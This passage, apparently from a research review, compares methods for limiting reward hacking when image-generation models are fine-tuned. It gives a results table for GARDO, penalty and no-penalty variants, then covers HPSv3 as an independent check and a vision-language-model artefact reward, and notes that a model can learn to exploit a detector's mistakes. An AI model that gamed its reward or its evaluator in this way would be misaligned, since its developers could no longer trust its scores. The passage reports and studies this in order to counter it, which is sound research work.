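| Text, penalty on all images | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.90 | 21.32 |
| Text, GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.92 | 21.60 |
| GenEval, original model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 0.83 | 21.84 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 0.73 | 15.60 |
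| GenEval, penalty on all images | 0.81 | 10.17 | 0.97 | 21.73 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 0.95 | 24.95 |

HPSv3 is the most independent measure, because ImageReward helps decide which images GARDO penalises and the diversity measure uses the same image features as the diversity bonus. Judged by HPSv3, GARDO prevented the damage on the text task and most of it on GenEval. Penalising every image gave higher HPSv3 scores, but the models trained this way had learned less of the task.

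Longer training still lowered some scores. Between 600 and 1,400 steps on the text task, GARDO's text accuracy rose to 0.96, but HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and diversity from 21.60 to 21.03. This may be because the moving reference slows the model's drift without limiting how far it drifts in total. A developer using weighted regression could use the disagreement measure to give suspicious images less weight, although He and colleagues didn't test this.

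Another option is to add a reward for the absence of defects. Hong and colleagues ask a vision-language model whether an image contains unintended artefacts, and use the probability of the answer "no" as an extra reward. They refined the question's wording automatically with about 200 labelled images. The resulting detector was 80% accurate on their 202 pairs, although tuning it on similar images may have raised its accuracy.

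On the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, training with HPSv2 lowered realism, as rated by GPT-4o, from 0.55 to 0.47. Adding the artefact reward raised realism to 0.66, while the aesthetic rating fell from 0.65 to 0.58. The method still needs testing on diffusion models. A developer who trains with an artefact detector needs a different one to evaluate the model, because it can learn to exploit the first detector's mistakes.
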